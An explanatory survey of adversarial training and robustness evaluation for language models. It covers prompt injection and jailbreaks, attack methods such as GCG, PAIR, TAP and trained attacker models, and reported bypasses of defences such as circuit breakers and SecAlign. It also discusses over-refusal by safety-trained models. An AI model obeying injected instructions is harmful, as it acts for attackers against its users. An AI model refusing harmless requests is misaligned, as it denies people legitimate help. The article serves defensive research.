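# Adversarial training with AI-generated attacks and feedback, and the evaluation of robustness against adaptive attackers

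## Attacks on language models and the terms used to describe them

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model safer by finding inputs that make it fail, then training it to handle them. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, most inputs are text, and a failure can be a dangerous answer or an unauthorised action. Deliberately searching for failures, by hand or automatically, is called red-teaming. People did most of it at first, but since 2022 AI systems have increasingly written the attacks and graded the responses. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a single attacking model with roughly as much computation as the company uses for the comparable stage of training its commercial models.

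### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks tokens one after another to make a response. Developers set the weights by training the network in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a vast and varied body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces a fluent, broadly knowledgeable model that is not yet good at following requests.

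Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect a much smaller set of worked examples, each pairing a request with a good response, and continue training on those. After that comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses and a person, a program or another model scores them. The score is the reward. *Controllable AI* (2026) gives the aim in one line:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\theta}}[R(x)]$$

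Here θ is the model's weights, x is a response the model produces with those weights, and R(x) is the reward for that response. Developers look for weights that maximize the average reward. RL is attractive for safety training largely because it needs only attacks and a way to score the model's responses, whereas fine-tuning on examples requires someone to supply the right response to every attack.

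An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the current state of its environment, reasons about what to do and calls a tool. The tool's output then becomes part of the text that the agent uses to choose its next action. A long task may repeat this cycle many times, and text from outside can enter each time.

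### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's unread email. The assistant calls a mail tool, which returns five messages. One is from a stranger and contains an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to add a lunch appointment to the user's calendar. The appointment would do no real damage, but an assistant that adds it has followed an instruction from someone who had no authority to give it.

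*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of public attack datasets, divides a model's input into a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), a user message, and data such as documents and tool outputs. The model should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data only as material to work with. But all of the input arrives as a single sequence of tokens, any of which can influence what the model does next. The model has to learn to distinguish instructions from data, and it learns this imperfectly.

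Developers therefore train models to rank their sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool output. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, discusses a case almost identical to the email example. It treats instructions in a shared email as information, so Claude should not obey them but should take into account that the email contains them. A good summary of the five messages might well mention that one of them contains instructions for AI assistants.

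A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions it should not obey. It is direct when the user supplies it and indirect when it sits in an email, web page or tool output. The stranger's message is an indirect injection. If the company that runs the email assistant has told it to produce only summaries, a user who types something designed to make it drop that rule is attempting a direct injection.

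A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the model's own safety training. It is an input that gets a model to give help it is trained to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malicious software as part of a piece of fiction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how much a model's behaviour worsens when a hazardous request is disguised. A "seed prompt" makes the request plainly, and an attack prompt makes the same request in altered form.

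*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) criticizes the common practice of treating prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing, though the two do overlap. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as an injection only if there is a trusted instruction for it to override. Making a translation tool write computer code is an injection, even though nobody would refuse to write the code in another setting. A disguised request for dangerous information, sent to a model with no system prompt, is a jailbreak but not an injection.

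Whether a text is an attack depends on its source as well as its wording. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which is routine if it comes from the user and sabotage if it comes from a web page. Similarly, if the user had written the calendar sentence in a note to herself and asked the assistant to carry out the note, booking the lunch would be correct. A filter that blocks every email containing an instruction would stop the stranger, but also make the assistant useless for much ordinary office work.

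### Refusing an attack and ignoring one

When a user attempts a jailbreak, the request itself is the problem, so the model can refuse it or answer in a safe and limited way. Refusal is the wrong response to the stranger's email, because the user made a reasonable request and still needs the summary, including anything worth knowing in the fifth message. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks both whether the agent carried out the attacker's task after an indirect injection and whether it completed the user's.

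An assistant can pass one check and fail the other. If it stops at the first suspicious sentence, it avoids booking the attacker's lunch but never writes the user's summary. If it writes a good summary and also books the lunch, the user may not notice the booking for days. An assistant can also fail both checks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent followed a planted email in the inbox, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and never wrote the reply.

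This difference also affects training. For injections, Wallace and colleagues reward the model for ignoring the malicious instruction and completing its original task. For jailbreaks, they score how close the response comes to a maximally harmful answer, and the attacking model is trained to raise that score while the defending model is trained to lower it. If the reward is poorly designed, a model can score very well on safety by refusing harmless requests too, which is known as over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's shorter account of the same project, acknowledges that a model that does less is harder to attack, but says this is not useful robustness.

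The lunch appointment is also a useful example because it is harmless. If the stranger's email had ordered the assistant to delete the whole mailbox and the assistant had declined, we could not tell whether it declined because the order came from a stranger or because deleting a mailbox looks dangerous whoever asks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations by giving their attacker random, harmless goals. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record some health readings. A model that resists only obviously harmful orders will fail this test. The researchers add that harmless steps can combine into harmful ones. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each normal administrative tasks,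 but together they make a ransomware attack.

### What the attacker knows and can do

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. It covers what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can query. In the email example, the attacker wants a calendar entry. He can send messages to the user, but he cannot edit the system prompt, the user's request or the model's weights. He may know which product the user has, and if he has his own account, he can test his attacks on that product first.

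Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker, GPT-Red, under a threat model of this kind. GPT-Red may alter one tool response or a set of unprivileged files in the defender's task. It is usually given the user's latest message and the content it will replace, and it has a limited number of trial runs against the defender. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. Without them, an attacker in training tends to learn to break the rules, for example by rewriting parts of the task that no real outsider could change.

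How much the attacker sees of the model itself matters as well. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

- Full access to the weights, often called white-box access. The attacker can inspect the network's internal states and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output.
- Access to output probabilities. The attacker sends inputs and sees how likely the model was to produce each possible token.
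- Access to text only. The attacker sees what the model wrote and nothing else.

Token probabilities help an attacker recognize near misses. If a new wording makes the calendar booking a hundred times more likely but still improbable, an attacker with probabilities will know to keep going, even though the text output shows only another failure. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to it. Outsiders attacking a commercial product usually have only text, but its developer can give an in-house attacker much more. GPT-Red often had access to token probabilities, and OpenAI let the attacker it trained against its browser agent read the agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users. More access does not guarantee better attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that gradient methods are still unreliable on language models, whose input is discrete words, and they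 generally recommend searching over text directly.

They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. This is an old convention in security, which they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Its purpose is to measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the tester's knowledge or computing power.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Attackers also differ in how much they adapt to the defence. A static attack is written in advance and never changed in response to it. For example, the stranger might copy a sentence from a public list of old injections and send it once.

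An attack can be defence-adaptive, iterative-adaptive or both. In a defence-adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. For example, if the stranger learns that the assistant's developer repeats the user's request after every email to keep the model's attention on it, he can write a message meant to get around that measure. In an iterative-adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack over repeated queries, based on the defender's responses. The stranger tries a message on his own copy of the assistant, looks at the result, rewrites the message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times.

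These two terms come from He and colleagues, who coined them because researchers call both kinds of attack "adaptive". Two other papers from 2026 use the word differently. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* uses it mainly for an attacker that knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, though the attacker also gets up to ten rounds of queries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses it for procedures that revise the injection in response to the defended model's behaviour. Their results may not be directly comparable, because the first paper mainly tests the effect of knowing the defence and the second tests the effect of repeated revision.

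The gap between static and adaptive results can be very large. Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Kurakin and colleagues report that the static attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Their own attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes while they search, still succeeded in November 2026, although the researchers tested the Gemini models without Google's additional protections.

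### The training loop

Adversarial training puts these pieces together in a cycle.

```
 1. Find attacks  ─────►  2. Grade responses  ─────►  3. Retrain the model
        ▲                                                     │
        │                                                     ▼
        └──────── remaining failures ────────  4. Test with a fresh attacker
```

For the email assistant, an attacker (a person, a program or another model) first writes many versions of the stranger's message and tries them on the defender, the model under attack. A grader then checks whether each version put a lunch in the calendar and whether the user got a proper summary. Developers retrain the model on the messages that worked, rewarding it when it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the job. Mathematically, they are trying to minimise the worst loss that an attacker can cause. Finally, they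 test the new model against an attacker not used in training, because a model can learn to resist one attacker's methods and remain vulnerable to another's. They use any attacks that still succeed in another round of training. Some developers run these steps in sequence, while others train the attacker and defender at the same time, each against the other, which is known as self-play.

Two questions hang over this procedure: does the loop produce robustness, and how would one know?

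Even developers who train their models against AI-generated attacks do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI compares it to scams aimed at people and thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company hopes to make attacks harder and more expensive. That goal is reasonable, but it does not specify how much harder attacks should become or for which attackers.

Attacks on image classifiers were easier to evaluate because researchers could fix the rules exactly. For example, they could let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and count the images that the classifier then got wrong. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are harder to evaluate because almost any text is a permissible attack, and whether a response counts as harmful is partly a matter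 of judgement. Testing every possible message is also infeasible. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different messages of only 50 tokens.

Testers have to search for attacks that work, and a search may find nothing only because the search method was weak. The experiments in *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, included PISmith, an attack program that learns from its own successes. Against most of the models and defences, PISmith's reward stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to learn from. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

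## Adversarial training as a worst-case optimisation problem

The training loop has an exact mathematical form, which researchers worked out for image classifiers before chatbots were in wide use. Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the average loss low, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the model is on one example. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has altered every example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as:

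$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\underset{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}{\max}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image, and 𝔼 is an average over images. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that increases the loss on each image the most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the altered images.

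The set 𝒮 defines the threat model. For images, it usually contains every change that moves each pixel value by at most a small amount ε. If the worst loss within 𝒮 is close to zero, no allowed change will fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. This attracted Mądry and colleagues to the formula because earlier defences had mostly targeted particular known attacks. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Developers instead train on the worst change their search finds, so the result depends on how good the search is.

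### Projected gradient descent on one image

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Take a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and took seven steps of size 2:

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each of the 3,072 values.
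2. Run the picture through the network, and compute the loss for the label "cat" and its gradient with respect to every value.
3. Add 2 to each value that would increase the loss if it went up, and subtract 2 from each value that would increase the loss if it went down.
4. If any value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds, then train the network to label the final picture "cat".

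In symbols, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where xᵗ is the picture after t rounds, α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient and Π is the projection. Suppose one value was originally 100 and the random start moved it to 103. If the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection returns to 108. Each round requires a pass through the network and back, so seven rounds make training roughly eight times as expensive.

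PGD can get stuck on a change that raises the loss but is not the worst possible. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network resistant to PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. The experiment can't rule out a rare, much worse change that a gradient-based search would miss.

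### What the image experiments found

The first practical version, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), was cruder. It took a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which the paper called the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by a quarter of its range. Adversarial training raised their network's accuracy on the attacked digits from 10.6% to 82.1%, while accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, and those networks still got more than 86% of the attacked digits wrong.

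Mądry and colleagues used the stronger inner step. On MNIST, their network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, which was much harder, their network scored 87.3% on clean images, down from 95.2% with ordinary training, and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

They also found that when the inner step was a one-step attack, networks trained at larger values of ε learned to handle only the narrow set of pictures that one step produces, and had no robustness against PGD. A single step reliably finds the worst change only if the loss keeps rising in a straight line. That is roughly true very close to the original picture, but further out the worst change may lie in another direction, where the network has had no training.

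Attacks computed in advance have a related weakness, because a perturbation is the worst case only for the weights it was computed on. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with PGD images computed on a normally trained copy of it, accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images. Training on a stored set of those images would therefore mean training against a very weak attack. The attack has to be recomputed as the weights change, which accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training.

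Even a perfect inner step covers only the changes in 𝒮. The MNIST network was trained with pixel changes of up to 0.3 of the range, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after that limit. It kept some resistance to attacks that limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8, so the training doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation either.

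RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on the original problem. It tests more than 120 models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks, and its main CIFAR-10 ranking uses a limit of 8/255. The best model in early 2021 classified about 66.6% of attacked pictures correctly. In a copy of the ranking from about 2024, which appears in *Initial Query*, a test prompt on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model scored 93.27% on clean pictures and 71.07% under attack. Its developers had trained it on 50 million additional synthetic images. Seven years after Mądry and colleagues' work, the best classifier on the list still got more than a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, even though the problem has only ten classes and the changes are hard to see. Rando and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

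### What breaks when the input is text

PGD can add 2 to a pixel value, but it cannot make a similarly small change to a word, because the next token in the vocabulary is a different word. An attacker can use gradients to identify replacements that look promising, but then has to try them one by one.

There is also no agreed set of small changes to replace 𝒮. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Rando and colleagues observe that without such a set, even trivial attacks, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence the user has just supplied, count as successes.

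The label causes trouble too. A picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat after the attack, so the correct answer is known. A harmful response has no such fixed label and can take countless forms, so training uses stand-ins. For each harmful request x, the developers supply one harmful reply ŷ and one safe reply yₛ, often a standard refusal. *MixAT* (2025) gives the general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}) - \log f_\theta(y_s\mid\hat{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

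$$\text{where}\quad \hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x)} \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')$$

f_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to input x, and 𝒩(x) is the set of attacks allowed on x. The second line is the inner step, which finds the input that makes the harmful reply most likely. The first two terms of the first line then make the harmful reply less likely and the safe one more likely. The last term trains on ordinary requests xᵤ with good replies yᵤ, because a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything. This is no longer quite the original problem. The attacker maximises the probability of one particular reply, which is only part of the loss that the defender minimises.

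Finally, the search is slow. A common method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of tokens to the end of a request, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests the shortlist and keeps the best. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks, reports that GCG took 20 minutes on an A100 AI chip to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, one chip would need almost two years to produce 50,000 attacks.

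### Training on attacks written in advance

The solution that needs the least computation is to leave out the inner step. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection published by Chen, Piet and colleagues in 2025, takes this approach. It puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate, specially marked parts of the input, then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct response ignores it.

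SecAlign, from an overlapping team, uses pairs of responses instead. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the current recipe in *Heads of Security*. Each training example contains a user's instruction and, in the untrusted part of the input, an injected instruction. The preferred response follows the user and the rejected response follows the injection. In the email example, the preferred response gives the summary and the rejected one books the lunch. The direct preference optimisation algorithm then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta-SecAlign-70B is an open-weight model made by applying this recipe to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The recipe doesn't search for attacks during training, so it needs only as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

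On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs, static attacks, prepared in advance, succeeded in 16% of cases against the original Llama and 5% against Meta-SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against Meta-SecAlign, and it succeeded on 82% of goals that it had not seen in training. When they applied the same method to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the success rate rose from 0% with static attacks to 85% with a trained attacker. An attacker trained only on the original Llama succeeded on 99% of goals against that model but only 4% against Meta-SecAlign, so reusing those attacks to test the defence would have made it look nearly perfect.

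The training also had side effects. Meta-SecAlign completed more of the user's tasks than the original Llama on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. But it answered 2.0% of school mathematics problems correctly when each followed one worked example, compared with 93.7% for the original. It often answered the worked example instead of the actual problem. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the training data, which consists of single exchanges, was too narrow, and think more varied data might help.

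Their own defence, Heads of Security, uses the same data but trains only 46,080 numbers in the 70-billion-weight model. These control how much attention each part of the network pays to untrusted text. The strongest trained attacker succeeded on 1% of goals against the Llama version and 10% against the GPT-OSS version. These results are encouraging, but the attacker trained against the GPT-OSS version succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. PISmith had the same problem in *RAISED*. An attack with full access to the weights reached a 50% success rate against Heads of Security, but it needed about three times as much computation as it did against SecAlign.

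### Searching for suffixes during training

R2D2, the adversarial training method that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench, reduces the computation needed for the inner step. It maintains a pool of 180 GCG attacks throughout training. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight attacks from the pool and improves each one for five rounds against the current weights, starting from where the last search stopped. It then trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even with this reduction in computation, training a 7-billion-weight model took 16 hours on eight A100s.

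GCG succeeded on 5.9% of test cases against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. Soon afterwards, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reported a 100% success rate against R2D2. The attack combined a prompt template suited to the model with a random search for a suffix, guided by token probabilities. R2D2 was especially sensitive to prompts containing worked examples.

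R2D2 also refused far too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that it would not respond to "Tell me a story" but would if the user asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands.

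### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues found a way to use PGD on text. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be changed by small amounts. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the inner step takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings of a harmful request, and each embedding may move by roughly 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The altered embeddings usually do not correspond to any real text, so a user could not type them. The researchers hope that a model which resists all such small changes to a request's embeddings will also resist real attacks on that request.

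CAT requires less computation than R2D2. One R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes, while one CAT attack takes ten of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes over a whole training run. The difference in money is smaller. *MixAT* estimates that an R2D2 run costs $192 and a CAT run costs $20.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the changes deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) use PGD to alter the internal activations at four layers, with a separate size limit at each, to make a harmful reply more likely. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so one change there might stand in for many different wordings. When they trained Llama 3 8B with a combination of LAT and embedding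 attacks, GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the method used about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2.

*MixAT* later tested all of these methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The attack columns below give the percentage of 40 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded. "Any of seven" counts a request if at least one of seven kinds of attack worked. The harmless requests are 250 questions designed to detect over-refusal.

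| Training | GCG | Paraphrases | PAIR | Any of seven | Harmless requests answered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | – |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 | $192 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 | $20 |
| LAT, with ordinary fine-tuning mixed in | 20.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 38.4 | $8 |
| LAT, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 45.0 | 62.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 | $8 |
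| Paraphrases only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

The pattern from the image experiments appears again. Training on GCG suffixes stopped GCG but left the model open to paraphrases, and training on paraphrases stopped those but left it open to GCG. MixAT combines the two approaches by paraphrasing a request and then perturbing the paraphrase's embeddings. This gave much better coverage but made the model less useful. On Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.0% before training to 40.0% after it. Precomputed attacks were worse here too. Generating all the training attacks on the original model raised the "any of seven" rate on Llama 3 8B from 25% to 52.5%.

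These numbers are rough. Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the LAT rows come from models that the MixAT researchers trained themselves. On Llama 3 8B, the LAT developers' released model did better than the retrained one, with 40.0% on "any of seven" against 67.5%. The PAIR results also reverse an earlier ranking: Xhonneux and colleagues had measured 10% for CAT and 40% for R2D2, while *MixAT* reports 42.5% and 7.5%. A success rate for one attack in one test is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

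Work on these methods continues. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical account of why resistance to altered embeddings carries over to real text. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change the average in the objective. An ordinary average gives every training example the same weight, so a few very successful attacks can get lost among many failures. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

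$$(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right]$$

where ℒ is the loss on one attacked example. When λ+κ is large, this is close to the ordinary average. When it is small, the examples with the highest losses dominate. The method adjusts λ during training, while κ is a fixed constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Zephyr-7B reduced the average attack success rate from 1.25% to zero. However, Zhang and colleagues averaged over four attacks: plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. They left out PAIR and paraphrasing, the attacks in the table that worked best against CAT. On Llama 3 8B, one version of CAT with WARDEN also reached zero but answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless queries.

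### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) targets the model's internal states as it starts to produce something harmful, instead of searching for attacks. Developers train the model on harmful text so that its internal states point in a different direction from those of the original model, and on ordinary text so that its states stay the same. If an attack later pushes the model towards a harmful answer, the redirected states should disrupt the answer, whatever the prompt. Training has no inner step, so it again takes the same compute as fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate fell from 44.5% to 2.5%.

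In the original evaluation of circuit breakers, attacks on the embeddings succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time against the two released models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) made three simple changes to that attack, including a different optimiser and several sampled responses per attack, and raised the success rate to 100% on both models. An attacker needs the weights to alter embeddings, so this result matters mainly for open-weight models. Text attacks have since worked as well. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 defences, including StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and circuit breakers.

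## How AI systems generate attacks, and why variety matters

Developers who need thousands of new attacks for training have a language model write them, because they can't rely on slow gradient searches or a fixed set of old attacks. The attacks are ordinary sentences, like those in a real user's message or a stranger's email, and the attacking model needs only the defender's responses to work. Such models now often find one weakness even in a defended model, but getting them to look for a second is much harder.

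### Prompted and trained attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion weights. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) labeled each answer as offensive or not. They found tens of thousands of offensive answers without writing the questions by hand.

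"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" compared four ways to make an attacking model write questions that draw harmful answers from a chatbot. The simplest is to prompt the attacker for questions, without training it on the results. A variant adds examples of earlier questions to the prompt. The other two methods change the attacker's weights, either by fine-tuning it on questions that worked or by RL, with a classifier's verdict on the chatbot's answer as the reward. Some methods gave more varied questions, which helps to cover many kinds of failure, while others gave harder ones. Later attackers have also had trouble combining variety with difficulty.

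Perez and colleagues also found other failures by changing the prompt. For example, the chatbot leaked private training data and gave out personal and hospital phone numbers as its own contact details. But someone had to think of each kind of failure before the attacker could look for it.

### Search guided by a language model

An attacker can also use the defender's answers without retraining, if a program feeds those answers back to it. PAIR, the rewriting attack used against R2D2, works this way. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several rewrites at each step, has a judge model score them and drops the weakest branches. The version that He and colleagues ran starts with three attacks, goes five levels deep and makes up to 250 attempts per task. Google DeepMind's swarm of note-sharing agents is a more recent, related method.

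A search that only follows the highest scores tends to produce many versions of one good attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search by keeping an archive of attacks, arranged as a table with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. At each step, a language model takes an attack from the archive and rewrites it to fit a chosen cell. A judge model compares the defender's response to the new attack with its response to the attack already in that cell, and the archive keeps the attack that drew the more harmful response. Because attacks compete only within a cell, one very successful style can't fill the whole table.

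The 2024 experiments produced hundreds of effective attacks, and *Rainbow Teaming* reports success rates above 90% on every model tested, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Many of the attacks also worked on other models. Fine-tuning on the attacks made models safer without making them less helpful. However, people choose the rows and columns of the method's table, so a style of attack they leave out has no cell.

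Search also takes a lot of computation when it starts again for every task. He and colleagues calculate that running TAP and an evolutionary search on all 420 of their test tasks could take up to 209,160 runs of the agent for each defence. They consider this reasonable for a final test on a smaller set of tasks, but impractical for producing training data. A trained attacker needs most of its computation during training, and can then write attacks for new tasks with little more.

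### Generated goals and a reward for novelty

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that did not work. To address this, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the task between two models. A version of GPT-4 brainstorms specific goals, such as getting ChatGPT to give advice on stealing a car, and a separate attacking model then learns to achieve them through reinforcement learning.

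The attacker's reward combines a moderation model's verdict, a rule for the particular goal, and a bonus for differing from earlier attempts. The rule stops the attacker from abandoning its assigned goal for whichever harmful answer is easiest to get, which a general harmfulness score would reward just as well. The reinforcement learning is "multi-step" because the attacker makes a series of attempts and earns the bonus by departing from its previous ones. The bonus is calculated by comparing the attacks' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent the meaning of a whole attack.

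### Group-relative policy optimisation

Most recent attackers of this kind learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. Any RL method has to judge whether a reward is better or worse than expected. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO needs no second model, because the attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal and the algorithm compares them with one another. The advantage of attack i in a group of G is

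$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where rᵢ is its reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose the attacker writes eight emails meant to get the lunch into the calendar, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the two successful emails more likely and the six failures less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the standard version also adds a penalty, called the KL term, for drifting from the original model.

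If all eight emails fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case. The attacker learns nothing from these emails, which is a serious problem against a well-defended model, because an untrained attacker may fail thousands of times in a row.

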